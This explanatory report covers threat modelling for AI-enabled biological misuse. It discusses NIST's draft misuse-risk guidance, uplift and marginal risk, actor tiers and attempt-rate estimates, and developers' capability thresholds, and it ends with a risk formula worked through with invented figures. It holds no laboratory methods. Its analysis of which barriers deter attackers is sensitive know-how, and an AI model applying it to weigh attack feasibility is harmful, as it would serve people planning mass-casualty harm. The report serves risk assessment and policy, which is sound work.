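# Threat models for deliberate and accidental biological misuse of AI, and limits on publishing them

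## What is a threat model for AI-enabled biological harm?

A threat model for AI-enabled biological harm is a structured account of who might cause such harm, how it might happen in general terms, how an AI system might contribute, how likely the harm is, and what its consequences would be. The harm is illness or death from a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) or a toxin (a poison that a living thing makes). People could cause such harm long before AI existed, so much of a threat model concerns other factors, such as motives, physical work and public defences. AI developers now have to judge whether releasing a model would make the harm more likely. A threat model helps them by breaking a worry that is too vague to test, such as "AI could help terrorists", into smaller claims that someone can check.

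### Dual use, biosafety and biosecurity

Biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and equipment can help make a cure or a weapon. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observes that the underlying science is the same whatever the purpose. An onlooker therefore often cannot tell beneficial work from harmful work by the technique alone. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes a similar view of made-to-order DNA and RNA, crediting the technology with driving progress while warning of "unintentional or deliberate misuse."

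Separate professions deal with those two possibilities. Biosafety protects people and the environment from accidents in legitimate work, through containment, training and review. Biosecurity keeps dangerous materials and knowledge away from people who would use them to do harm. *Request for Comment* (2026), from the US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of biomedical research, contains a draft biosafety policy. It would replace guidelines that are almost fifty years old, extend coverage to all biohazards and strengthen the local committees that review experiments. Some rules serve both biosafety and biosecurity. For example, the Federal Select Agent Program, as Batalis described it in 2024, requires anyone in the United States who holds, uses or transfers certain high-risk pathogens and toxins to register, regardless of who funds the work.

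### General language models and biological AI models

"AI" in this field covers two kinds of tool. A general language model is trained on a wide range of text and other data, and users can ask it questions in plain language on almost any subject. A biological AI model is trained on biological data, and specialists use it to analyse, predict or design sequences, structures or functions. The usual worry about general models is that they might help people with little training, while the worry about biological models is more that they might extend what trained people can do.

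*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of biological threats and defences (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats the governance of the two kinds under separate headings. The separation is useful, but the two kinds overlap because a general model can operate specialist software. NIST describes one test set-up in which a language model answers a biological question with the bioinformatics tools a human would use.

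### Hazard, capability and risk

Hazard, capability and risk mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. In email fraud, the hazard is the deceptive message, which can cost someone their savings. A capability is something a tool can do. For example, a writing program might produce a flawless message in a language the fraudster doesn't speak. The risk is the probability of the loss combined with its size.

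The three can change independently. A better writing program is a gain in capability. If banks then start holding large transfers for a day, the risk may fall even though the program is as capable as before. If more criminals learn that the fraud is profitable, the risk rises, again without any change in the program.

NIST's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) supplies much of the field's vocabulary. A foundation model is, roughly, a large model trained on broad data that users can apply to many tasks. The guideline defines risk as a composite of a harm's probability and magnitude, and misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm.

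NIST's scope excludes smaller, domain-specific models and accidents, both of which matter for biology. Many biological AI models are small and domain-specific, and NIST acknowledges that people can misuse such models too. Excluding accidents also excludes accidental misuse, in which the user intends no harm. Batalis, by contrast, traces both deliberate misuse and laboratory accidents.

### The four parts of a threat profile

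A threat model usually has many entries, one for each way in which things could go wrong. NIST calls an entry a threat profile. In Practice 1.2 of the draft, NIST asks developers to identify four things for each one, and the e-mail fraud can stand in for a real case:

1. The actor or actors who might misuse the model. Here, a small gang with little money and no foreign languages.
2. The chain of tasks that leads to the harm. The gang must find victims, write to them, persuade them to pay and get the money out of reach.
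3. The relevance of the model's abilities to each task. The writing program helps a great deal with the message and hardly at all with moving the money.
4. The harm that the model could help the actor bring about. Some number of people lose some amount of savings.

The third part matters most, and it depends on the second being complete. If the gang has no means of moving money, a perfect message gains it nothing. The lack of those means is a barrier, the field's word for anything that keeps an actor from causing harm, and an analyst who lists only the tasks where AI helps will miss it. NIST's draft is inconsistent on this point. Practice 1.2 begins from the tasks "required to realize harm", whereas the glossary begins from the tasks that an actor might accomplish using the model. Practice 1.2 is the better starting point because the glossary version, read literally, would let a developer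 leave out every step in which the model plays no part.

Batalis divides the chain of steps toward biological harm into two phases, planning and design and physical execution, and adds that in practice people return to earlier steps and repeat them. Language models can most obviously help with the first phase. How much they can help with the second is one of the main disagreements in the field.

One ability can belong to several profiles. NIST gives the example of a model that finds software flaws automatically. A criminal organisation and a nation state would use it differently, so each needs its own profile. The same goes for biology, where the actors range from lone individuals to governments.

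NIST recommends that developers list the profiles before training a model. Because they can't test the model yet, they forecast its abilities from similar models already in use, which NIST calls proxy models, and supplement this with real data, case studies and expert opinion. They should also record why the list seems complete enough and how they will add new profiles. They then assess the risk (Practice 1.3) by estimating, for each profile, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. These estimates should account for how many malicious actors there may be, what they want, what they can do and how well prepared society is. NIST also suggests that developers compare their past predictions with what proxy models did once deployed, where that information is available.

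### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

Most published numbers about AI and biology are test scores, which measure how well a model did on certain tasks under certain conditions. A high score alone doesn't measure danger, because it is evidence about only the third of the four parts of the threat profile.

In the draft, NIST cautions that harm to the public often requires a whole chain of tasks, and the model may help with only a few of them. The rest may require physical infrastructure or a means of distribution. Existing controls on physical materials may affect the real risk far more than the model does, and the actor may already have better tools for the purpose. NIST adds that performance on one task is a poor predictor of performance on another, even when the two look related. An inexpensive early test can suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic testing fails to confirm.

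Scores can also make a model look safer than it is. An evaluator with a week and a modest budget may get less out of a model than a determined actor with a year. NIST therefore asks evaluators to get the best performance they can from the model by adjusting prompts, adding software around it or training it further. It also asks them to account for any remaining gap in effort when they interpret the result. Testers cannot easily imitate a malicious actor, because a fully realistic rehearsal could itself be dangerous or unethical.

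NIST proposes using quick tests mainly to rule out danger. If a model does badly on easy tasks related to the harm, even after testers have tried hard to make it do well, the developer has some reason to think it lacks the ability. The harder the testers tried, the stronger that reason is. If the model does well, or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to slower and more precise measurements.

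Some tests resemble actual misuse much more closely. NIST accepts that a measurement can be representative enough for a developer to infer directly from the result how useful the model would be in the real world. Even then, the result doesn't measure the chance that somebody attempts the task, completes the other tasks and gets past the defences.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they already had. The word has no settled use. Some writers apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, some only to help for people who mean harm, and some to the difference between one version of a model and the next.

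The standard way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people different tools and have them attempt the same task. NIST explains in the draft that evaluators have to observe people and models working together, rather than test the model alone, because many tasks do not divide neatly between them.

A recent example from outside biology shows the method. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same piece of AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the uplift of one model over another, and the study did not compare either group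 with people who had no AI. Interpreting any uplift result starts with checking what the comparison group had.

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds to the risk that exists without it. NIST builds the whole draft around marginal risk and asks developers to measure it against the tools that actors already have, including existing AI models.

Uplift and marginal risk can come apart by a wide margin. Suppose the fraudsters send 10,000 e-mails. Without the writing program one recipient in 100 tries to pay, and with it three in 100 do, so on that task the program triples the gang's success. If the bank blocks 99 of every 100 such payments, the number of people who lose money goes from one to three, and the program has added two victims. If the bank blocks none, the number goes from 100 to 300, and the same program with the same uplift has added 200. (The figures are invented, and they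 leave out any new fraudsters whom the program might attract.)

A threat model that counts only what an AI model adds to existing resources avoids attributing to the model help that a library would have supplied. Batalis wrote in December 2024 that much of the information chatbots offered was already widely available without them. That judgement concerned information from the chatbots of the time, and it does not settle what a much stronger model adds when it can plan, correct mistakes and run software.

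An estimate of marginal risk means little without a stated baseline. If every developer compares its new model with the best one already on the market, each increase can look small while the total risk climbs. Ten successive models that each raise the risk by 5 percent would together raise it by about 63 percent, though no developer would have reported a large marginal risk. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available before capable language models existed, avoids this problem. However, it doesn't measure the effect of releasing one more model today, because withholding that model would not remove the others already available.

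### What became of NIST's draft

AI 800-1, NIST's guidance on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models, is voluntary and still a draft. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, released the first version in July 2024, received comments from more than 70 experts, and released a second on 15 January 2025. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists changes that include an appendix on chemical and biological misuse and a stronger emphasis on marginal risk. Part of the guidance's mandate came from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked five days after the second draft appeared.

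The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the status as "processing consultation". A year later, the January 2025 draft is still the last AI 800-1 item on NIST's list of news from the unit, and there is no sign that NIST has formally withdrawn it.

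The unit has changed its name twice. In June 2025, according to NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The agency now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI systems in general. The centre still covers biology, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists biosecurity among the "demonstrable risks" on which the centre's evaluations will focus.

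NIST's newer guidance is about measurement. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests, for comment until 31 March 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* followed on 24 November 2026 with a draft, SP 2400-801, that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Better measurement of uplift would strengthen the third part of a threat profile. The 2025 draft is still a convenient reference for the actor, the chain of tasks and the harm, but it is only a proposal.

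### Who builds these models

AI 800-1 is written mainly for AI developers because, according to NIST, they know the most about how a model works and can act earliest. They know less about the biology, and NIST warns that they may lack access to the necessary expertise and that information about some of these risks is closely guarded.

Governments are better placed to study sensitive threats because their agencies can do so in classified settings. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities and works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Its predecessor and the British government's AI institute jointly tested a model before its release.

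Independent evaluators such as METR provide measurements that don't rely on a developer grading its own models. Academics and policy institutes, such as the Harvard and Georgetown groups, mostly work from public material and study every stage of a harm, including those that don't involve AI.

These groups do not all use the same threat model. NIST encourages developers to share their threat profiles with others and the public, except for sensitive details, but sharing alone would not produce agreement. Batalis found in 2024 that people often cite biological risk as a concern about AI without agreeing on which outcomes should count. Two teams can therefore test the same model and disagree about its danger because they had different harms in mind.

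## Who are the possible actors, and how are their motives, resources and numbers described?

Threat models describe actors by their resources (training, staff and money), motives and numbers, because an evaluator who has a lone amateur in mind will interpret a test result differently from one who has a government laboratory in mind. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists the "threat source" as one of three elements of a risk analysis, along with the setting in which people use a model and the ability that enables the harm. The lab evaluated 18 models and could not rule out that most had reached its early-warning level for biology and chemistry. It added that stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling.

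### Resources, from lone amateurs to state-level teams

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, sorts possible actors into five tiers.

| Tier | Headcount | Training | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1 to 5 | An undergraduate degree at most | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1 to 5 | PhDs in a relevant field | $10,000 to $1 million |
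| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of specialists | Relevant PhDs | $1 million to $100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of specialists | Relevant PhDs | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A full team, size not specified | World-class experts from industry and academia | Over $100 million, up to $10 billion |

A moderately capable group may have ties to a state, and a highly capable one probably does.

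Different kinds of actor have overlapping budgets, so a budget alone does not show where an actor belongs on the scale. By the estimates Righetti uses, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo underground with a chemical weapon in 1995, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. The South African and Iraqi governments spent about $30 million and $80 million on their biological programmes. The Soviet programme cost about $35 billion, which is above the top of the scale. Money does not guarantee results either, as Aum tried several times to make biological agents, failed, and turned to chemical weapons.

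Most terrorists have far less to spend. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws on an earlier analysis of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost only about $900,000 in 2026 dollars.

In the table, only training separates the two lowest tiers, and a good AI tutor might partly replace that training. This is one reason Righetti concentrates on "lone wolves", individuals or groups of up to five who take no direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. They are among the least able actors today, so AI could increase their abilities the most.

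### Why few have sought mass harm by disease

Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by violent non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these attempts, 130 involved biological agents. Lone individuals made 14 percent of all the attempts (82) but 37 percent of the biological ones (48). No terrorist has yet started an epidemic, and the few publicly known plots that aimed at mass murder did not involve pathogens that cause epidemics.

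The terrorism literature offers several reasons for this restraint. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, which bombings and assassinations bring with much less trouble. A contagious disease can also kill the attacker's own supporters. Al-Qaeda and ISIS both steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. Lone attackers tend to choose simple plots, and large groups can be cautious too. Al-Qaeda at first doubted the plan for 11 September because of its scale and complexity.

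All of these reasons have exceptions. Doomsday cults, and some extreme environmentalists and anti-natalists (people who think it is wrong to have children), might welcome mass death. A lone attacker has fewer allies to protect. A new kind of attack may appeal to someone who wants to shock, and al-Qaeda eventually carried out the plan it had doubted. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed thought the wish to cause an epidemic was exceptionally rare, though several considered a "once-in-a-generation" attempt plausible.

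Past attackers may have avoided biological weapons because they did not want them or because they thought they could not make them. If they did not want them, better tools will change little. If they thought they could not make them, better tools may lead to attempts that could not be predicted from the historical record. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since people who considered such weapons often cited the difficulty as their reason for not pursuing them.

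NIST's draft guideline therefore counts motivation as a barrier, alongside technical and operational ones, and notes that AI may weaken it by making a task look manageable. A person might begin because of a confident but wrong answer, and AI would then have increased the number of attempts without increasing anyone's ability. Righetti includes a modest version of this effect. In the scenario where AI gives strong help, the attempt rate doubles among people without a biology PhD and stays the same among those with one.

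Motive also includes persistence. Righetti estimates that, of the would-be attackers who put in at least one month of effort, 32 percent would last three months, 16 percent six months and 8 percent a year. The estimate combines case studies of bomb plots, data on how terrorists prepare, and a survey of forecasters. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. If most people give up this early, AI will add many successful amateurs only by helping those who would otherwise have stopped within three to six months. A model that shortened a two-year project to eighteen months would help very few of them.

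Terrorist cases are a poor guide to governments. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment found that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Most of the staff in a state programme may not know its hostile purpose. The Soviet organisation Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Their individual attitudes would therefore have revealed little about Biopreparat's purpose.

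### Numbers and attempt rates

The attempt rate is the share of capable people who would try to cause the harm in a given year. Righetti calls it the radicalisation rate and counts anyone who would put in at least a month of effort. Multiplying this rate by the number of capable people gives the expected number of attempts per year.

A large population with a tiny attempt rate can matter as much as a small, committed group. Suppose a violent sect has ten members, each with a 1 percent chance of making an attempt this year. The expected number of attempts is 0.1, the same as for ten million people who each have a one in a hundred million chance. However, a security service that knows of the sect can watch all its members, which is impossible with a population of ten million.

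Righetti estimated the size of three populations, counting only people with enough money to make an attempt. For laboratory biologists with PhDs, Righetti started with about 2,600 new US doctorates a year and multiplied by 16 to cover earlier graduates of working age, by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to extend the figure to the rest of the world. This gave a little under 90,000, which Righetti raised to 150,000 after checking it against private sources. Similar steps gave about 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and about 200 million others. Each figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more, but STEM graduates clearly far outnumber PhD biologists, by roughly 130 to one.

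The attempt rates are much less certain. Righetti's central estimates are 0.3 attempts per million capable people per year for the PhD biologists, 0.03 for the STEM graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. For comparison, the United States has 50 to 80 homicides per million people per year, around two thousand times the rate for the STEM graduates.

Even at such low rates, the number of capable people matters a great deal. If 100,000 STEM graduates were capable of the harm, a rate of 0.03 per million a year would imply one attempt in about 330 years. If AI made ten million of them capable, the same rate would imply one about every three years. Both population sizes are only illustrations. The second figure assumes that the newly capable would be as likely to try as those who were capable already. They might be less likely, because people who acquire a rare skill for a harmful purpose are unusually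 determined, or more likely, if the ease of the task is itself tempting.

Righetti compared several ways of estimating the rate:

- Past cases. Righetti used a narrower count of 13 instances between 1993 and 2024 in which people pursued biological agents, and a researcher's judgement that about two involved STEM graduates who might have switched to an epidemic weapon had they been able to. This gives about 0.01 per million a year.
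- Other rare violence. Public lists show about 32 plots or attempts to assassinate a US president per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. Righetti thinks attempts to cause an epidemic are probably rarer, but kept the figure because the records may miss many of them.
- Extreme beliefs. Multiplying the number of people who hold certain ideologies by the share of extremists who turn violent gives between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million. Righetti considers this a lower bound, because it covers only three ideologies.
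- Forecasts. Biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records gave answers for STEM graduates that ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million. Righetti treats these as an upper bound and suspects that some respondents misread the question.

The highest of these numbers is five million times the lowest. Righetti's own range for STEM graduates, 0.003 to 0.3 per million, is far narrower, but Righetti had to judge which methods to trust, because the data alone would not have narrowed the range.

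More data would be of limited help because many attempts never reach the public record. The plotter gives up, or the police stop the plot and keep quiet about it. For one toxin, public sources list about eight US incidents this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, so an average over past decades may poorly predict the next decade. News coverage might inspire imitators, as some studies suggest it does with suicides and public shootings. Yet the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or ISIS.

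The attempt rate also depends on ability. A person who expects a year of work and a 1 percent chance of success has less reason to start than one who expects three months and a 20 percent chance. Specialists are also more aware that the option exists. For these reasons, Righetti gives PhD biologists ten times the attempt rate of STEM graduates. A model that multiplies a fixed attempt rate by a growing number of capable people may therefore understate the effect of AI. Righetti expects uncertainty about attempt rates to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about the model's other inputs, though governments with secret information may be able to reduce it further.

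### Wider access and a higher ceiling

AI could add to the danger by giving more people abilities that experts already have, which would increase the number of capable actors. It could also enable the best experts to do things that nobody can do now, which may barely change that number while making the worst possible outcome worse. Righetti mainly analyses the first effect and suggests reading the results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems at a given level of ability.

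The least skilled actors have the most to gain relative to what they could do before, because they lack the experts a state team can already consult. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while their lack of expertise and practical skill still limits them. Organised groups can act on the same information more easily because they pool skills and facilities. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a team combines it with specialist staff, unpublished data and advanced equipment.

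Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises a beginner's chance of success from 0.1 percent to 1 percent and a strong team's from 40 percent to 50 percent. The beginner's chance grows tenfold and the team's by only a quarter, but the team gains 10 percentage points and the beginner only 0.9. If a success by either did equal harm, AI would add as much expected harm through beginners as through teams when beginners made about eleven attempts for every attempt by a team. If a team could do much more harm, it would take many more beginners. Analysts may therefore agree on how much an AI model helps each group but disagree about which group deserves more attention, because they differ on how often each group tries or how much worse a team's success would be.

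Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial that recruited only beginners would miss the greatest uplift.

### Insiders

An insider has legitimate access through their job to knowledge, materials or equipment that other people cannot easily obtain. A threat model that classifies actors only by headcount and budget does not capture this advantage, because an insider can be one person with no money. The FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, a researcher who worked with the agent used in the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, of carrying them out.

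Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk because their position lets them bypass checks on identity, permission and behaviour. Safeguards built into an AI model are therefore less effective against them. Insiders may also need little help from AI, so testing how much a model helps amateurs is of little use in assessing the risk from insiders. Employers and laboratories are better able than AI developers to notice a change in a staff member's behaviour.

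### An actor taxonomy for open-weight models

Describing actors in advance matters most when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it privately, and the developer can't withdraw it or watch how people use it. Zhang wrote the taxonomy with such releases in mind and submitted it as a master's project at Tsinghua University in June 2026. It covers cyberattacks as well as biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each actor gets a rating on six attributes:

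- technical sophistication, meaning skill with AI systems, from typing prompts to changing a model's weights
- prior knowledge of the harmful field, without AI
- organisational capacity, from a single person to an institution of a hundred or more
- operational infrastructure, from publicly available resources to large permanent facilities
- financial capacity, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
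- time horizon, from less than a day to more than six months

Infrastructure has four levels and the other five attributes have five each, which allows 12,500 combinations. The second infrastructure level, "privileged", covers insiders, who have access through a job or institution. Someone can therefore rate low on money and organisation and still have access to a well-equipped laboratory.

Zhang's example for biology is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, with good subject knowledge, little money and only basic skill with AI. This mixture affects how an evaluator should test the model, and a summary such as "moderately capable" would hide it. The researcher already knows most of what a quiz would cover, so Zhang recommends recruiting specialists instead of undergraduates and studying how much a model helps them plan.

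Zhang's taxonomy describes actors' capacities but not their motives or how many people fit each profile. It can make a test more realistic, but it cannot be used to judge how much the result matters. Righetti's tiers are cruder but include estimates of both motive and numbers. To assess risk, an analyst needs Zhang's detail to design the test and estimates like Righetti's to interpret the result.

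### Which actors the developers' thresholds assume

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. It usually refers, explicitly or implicitly, to a type of person the model would help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest US developers, compared six companies' thresholds as of May 2025 in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*. It found full agreement on only one type of actor: people with little scientific training, whom a model might significantly help to create biological threats.

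Zhang later examined twelve developers' published safety frameworks as they stood on 21 April 2026. The table shows how eight of these developers describe the actors they worry about in connection with biological and similar weapons.

| Developer | Less skilled actors | More skilled actors |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not subject experts | None described |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a STEM degree | Moderately resourced teams with expert backing |
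| G42 | People with only introductory experience of biology | None described |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | None described |
| Magic | Malicious non-experts | Experts |
| Meta | Low- and moderate-skill actors, including small cells | High-skill actors, including well-resourced groups |
| Microsoft | Low-skill actors, and medium-skill ones with a STEM education | Experts with PhD-level education |
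| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Experts |

Other developers, including Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, do not describe a particular actor for these weapons. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over a model after its release.

In the version that the Forum reproduced, Microsoft's framework treats the same amount of help as riskier when the recipient is less skilled or the threat is new. Giving an expert some help with a known threat is medium risk. Giving meaningful help is high risk if the recipient has a STEM education and the threat is known, or if the recipient is an expert and the threat is novel. The risk is critical if a model makes a known threat much easier for a low-skilled actor, or gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous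 novel threat.

The frameworks' wording leaves a lot to judgement. Zhang asks what makes an actor "well-resourced" and where low skill ends and medium skill begins, which many of the frameworks do not specify. The Forum makes a similar complaint about "significant" uplift. In 2025, Anthropic's baseline for measuring a model's help was the online resources of 2023, while OpenAI's was the tools available in 2021. Two developers could therefore mean different things when they say that a model has not crossed the novice threshold.

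### From novices towards skilled users

In September 2025 Anthropic was still concentrating on whether models could help non-experts produce biological threats, according to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The company acknowledged that other scenarios existed and that governments knew more about the plans and intentions of hostile actors.

A year later, Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that it had aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices, because those models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user. It could no longer say its newest models were below that level, since they can help with complex research. The company had already launched one of them, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz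 called the range of questions that sent users to an older model "sometimes comically" broad.

The report's five biological cases all involved working scientists, whom Anthropic did not accuse of intending harm. A separate review of 30 days of use connected with institutions of adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is good evidence that skilled people linked to such states want to use the models, but weak evidence about how many of them have harmful aims, because the developer usually cannot see the purpose of the work. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests tend to come from unsophisticated people, so a count of obvious threats will over-represent amateurs.

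Anthropic's two current thresholds correspond roughly to the risk that more people could make weapons and the risk that the worst possible attack could become more harmful. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

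Anthropic has treated several models as having reached the lower threshold, and it has become less confident in its judgements about the higher one, CB-2. In the document that accompanied Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 "with some uncertainty" for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access directly.

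An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that this conclusion depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The choice of actor helps explain this. An evaluator can recruit students to test whether a model helps beginners, but needs rare specialists to judge whether it can replace one of them.

If ability can jump from one model to the next, a finding that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed the threshold is weak evidence of how close its successor will be to replacing a scarce expert. Repeated findings of "not crossed" would be reassuring if ability rose smoothly, because a developer could then see the threshold approaching.

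## How does a model get from an AI system's abilities to a chance of harm?

An analyst turns a test result into a chance of harm by combining it with estimates of the other obstacles a person would face, how many such people there are, how many of them would try, and what would happen if one succeeded. The analyst multiplies these estimates together, and most of them have little to do with AI.

### Technical, operational and motivational barriers

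An appendix to NIST's draft guideline describes three kinds of barrier to chemical and biological misuse. Technical barriers are scientific difficulties, including gaps in expertise and skills that people acquire only through practice. Operational barriers are logistical, such as suppliers' checks on customers and the need for money, time, staff and premises. Motivational barriers include fear of being traced, respect for international norms and the belief that the task is too hard. Many people also never have the idea.

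NIST expects AI to weaken technical barriers more readily than operational ones, because a language model can explain a procedure but can't provide a place to carry it out. AI may also weaken a motivational barrier by reducing the need for collaborators, since someone who no longer has to recruit an expert doesn't risk the expert refusing or telling the police.

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed for the GovAI report compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. No single barrier stops every attempt, and losing one would not make success certain. Removing one barrier adds little risk if the others are strong, but removing two can add more risk than removing each alone would add in total. This is why the calculation multiplies the chances of getting past each barrier.

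### Choosing a scenario

An analyst cannot do the calculation for every imaginable scenario. NIST suggests starting with a representative set that covers different scales of harm and then judging each scenario by three factors:

- Severity: how much harm would follow if the actor succeeded.
- Counterfactual effect: how much risk the AI model would add to what the actor could do already.
- Likelihood of overcoming barriers: how probable it is that AI will gain the abilities needed to get an actor past particular barriers in the period under study.

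A scenario can rate high on one factor and low on another. In the earlier example of e-mail fraud, emptying a central bank's accounts would be far more severe than robbing pensioners. But if the only gangs capable of robbing a central bank already employ excellent writers, a writing program would have almost no counterfactual effect on that crime. It might have a much larger effect on fraud against pensioners.

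NIST gives no rule for combining the three factors. It accepts that precise figures may be hard to produce and asks developers to record their assumptions, the weight they gave each factor and how they treated uncertainty. It also suggests structured ways of consulting experts, such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own.

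### The formula

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI, gives a general formula for risk, which multiplies how often people start a harmful course of action by the probability that they complete it and the harm that results. Murray and colleagues developed the method on cyberattacks but intend it for biological weapons too.

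Righetti splits the same three terms into six and does part of the calculation separately for each type of person:

**Expected deaths per year = (sum over types of A × L × O × R) × E × D**

The letters stand for the following:

- A is the number of people of one type who have enough money to try.
- L is the share of them who could do the laboratory work under good conditions.
- O is the share of those people who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police.
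- R is the yearly attempt rate among capable people.
- E is the chance that a completed attack escalates into an epidemic.
- D is the average number of deaths if it does.

Multiplying A, L and O gives the number of people of one type who could succeed, and multiplying that by R gives the number of successful attacks expected from that type in a year. The analyst adds up the attacks expected from all types and multiplies the total by E to get the expected number of epidemics per year. When that number is small, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one epidemic in a year. Multiplying the expected number of epidemics by D gives the expected deaths per year.

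The analyst finds the marginal risk by doing the calculation for a world with the AI model and a world without it, then subtracting the second result from the first. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a shorter formula with the same subtraction. They point out that AI can increase the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, or the harm from each success. A test of whether AI helps people in a laboratory gives direct evidence only about the chance of success.

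### A worked example

The figures below are invented and describe no real threat. They cover a small group of specialists and a much larger group of amateurs.

| | Specialists | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (A) | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Share able to do the work (L) | 10% | 1% |
| Share whom nothing else would stop (O) | 50% | 50% |
| People who could succeed (A × L × O) | 5,000 | 50,000 |
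| Attempts per million capable people a year (R) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Together the two groups produce 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. If one attack in ten escalates (E), the chance of an epidemic is 0.1 percent a year. If an epidemic kills a million people on average (D), the expected deaths are 1,000 a year. This figure is an average over 999 years in which nobody dies and one year in which a million people do.

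Now suppose that some of the inputs double.

| Change | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Amateurs' ability (L) doubles | 1,500 |
| Amateurs' attempt rate (R) doubles | 1,500 |
| Both of these double | 2,500 |
| The chance of escalation (E) doubles | 2,000 |
| The chance of escalation and the average deaths (D) both double | 4,000 |

Doubling the amateurs' ability raises the total by only half, because specialists account for half the risk. That change alone adds 500 deaths, as does doubling the amateurs' attempt rate alone. Doubling both adds 1,500, because people who are both newly able and newly willing cause another 500. An analyst who studied the two changes separately and added the results would miss those last 500 deaths.

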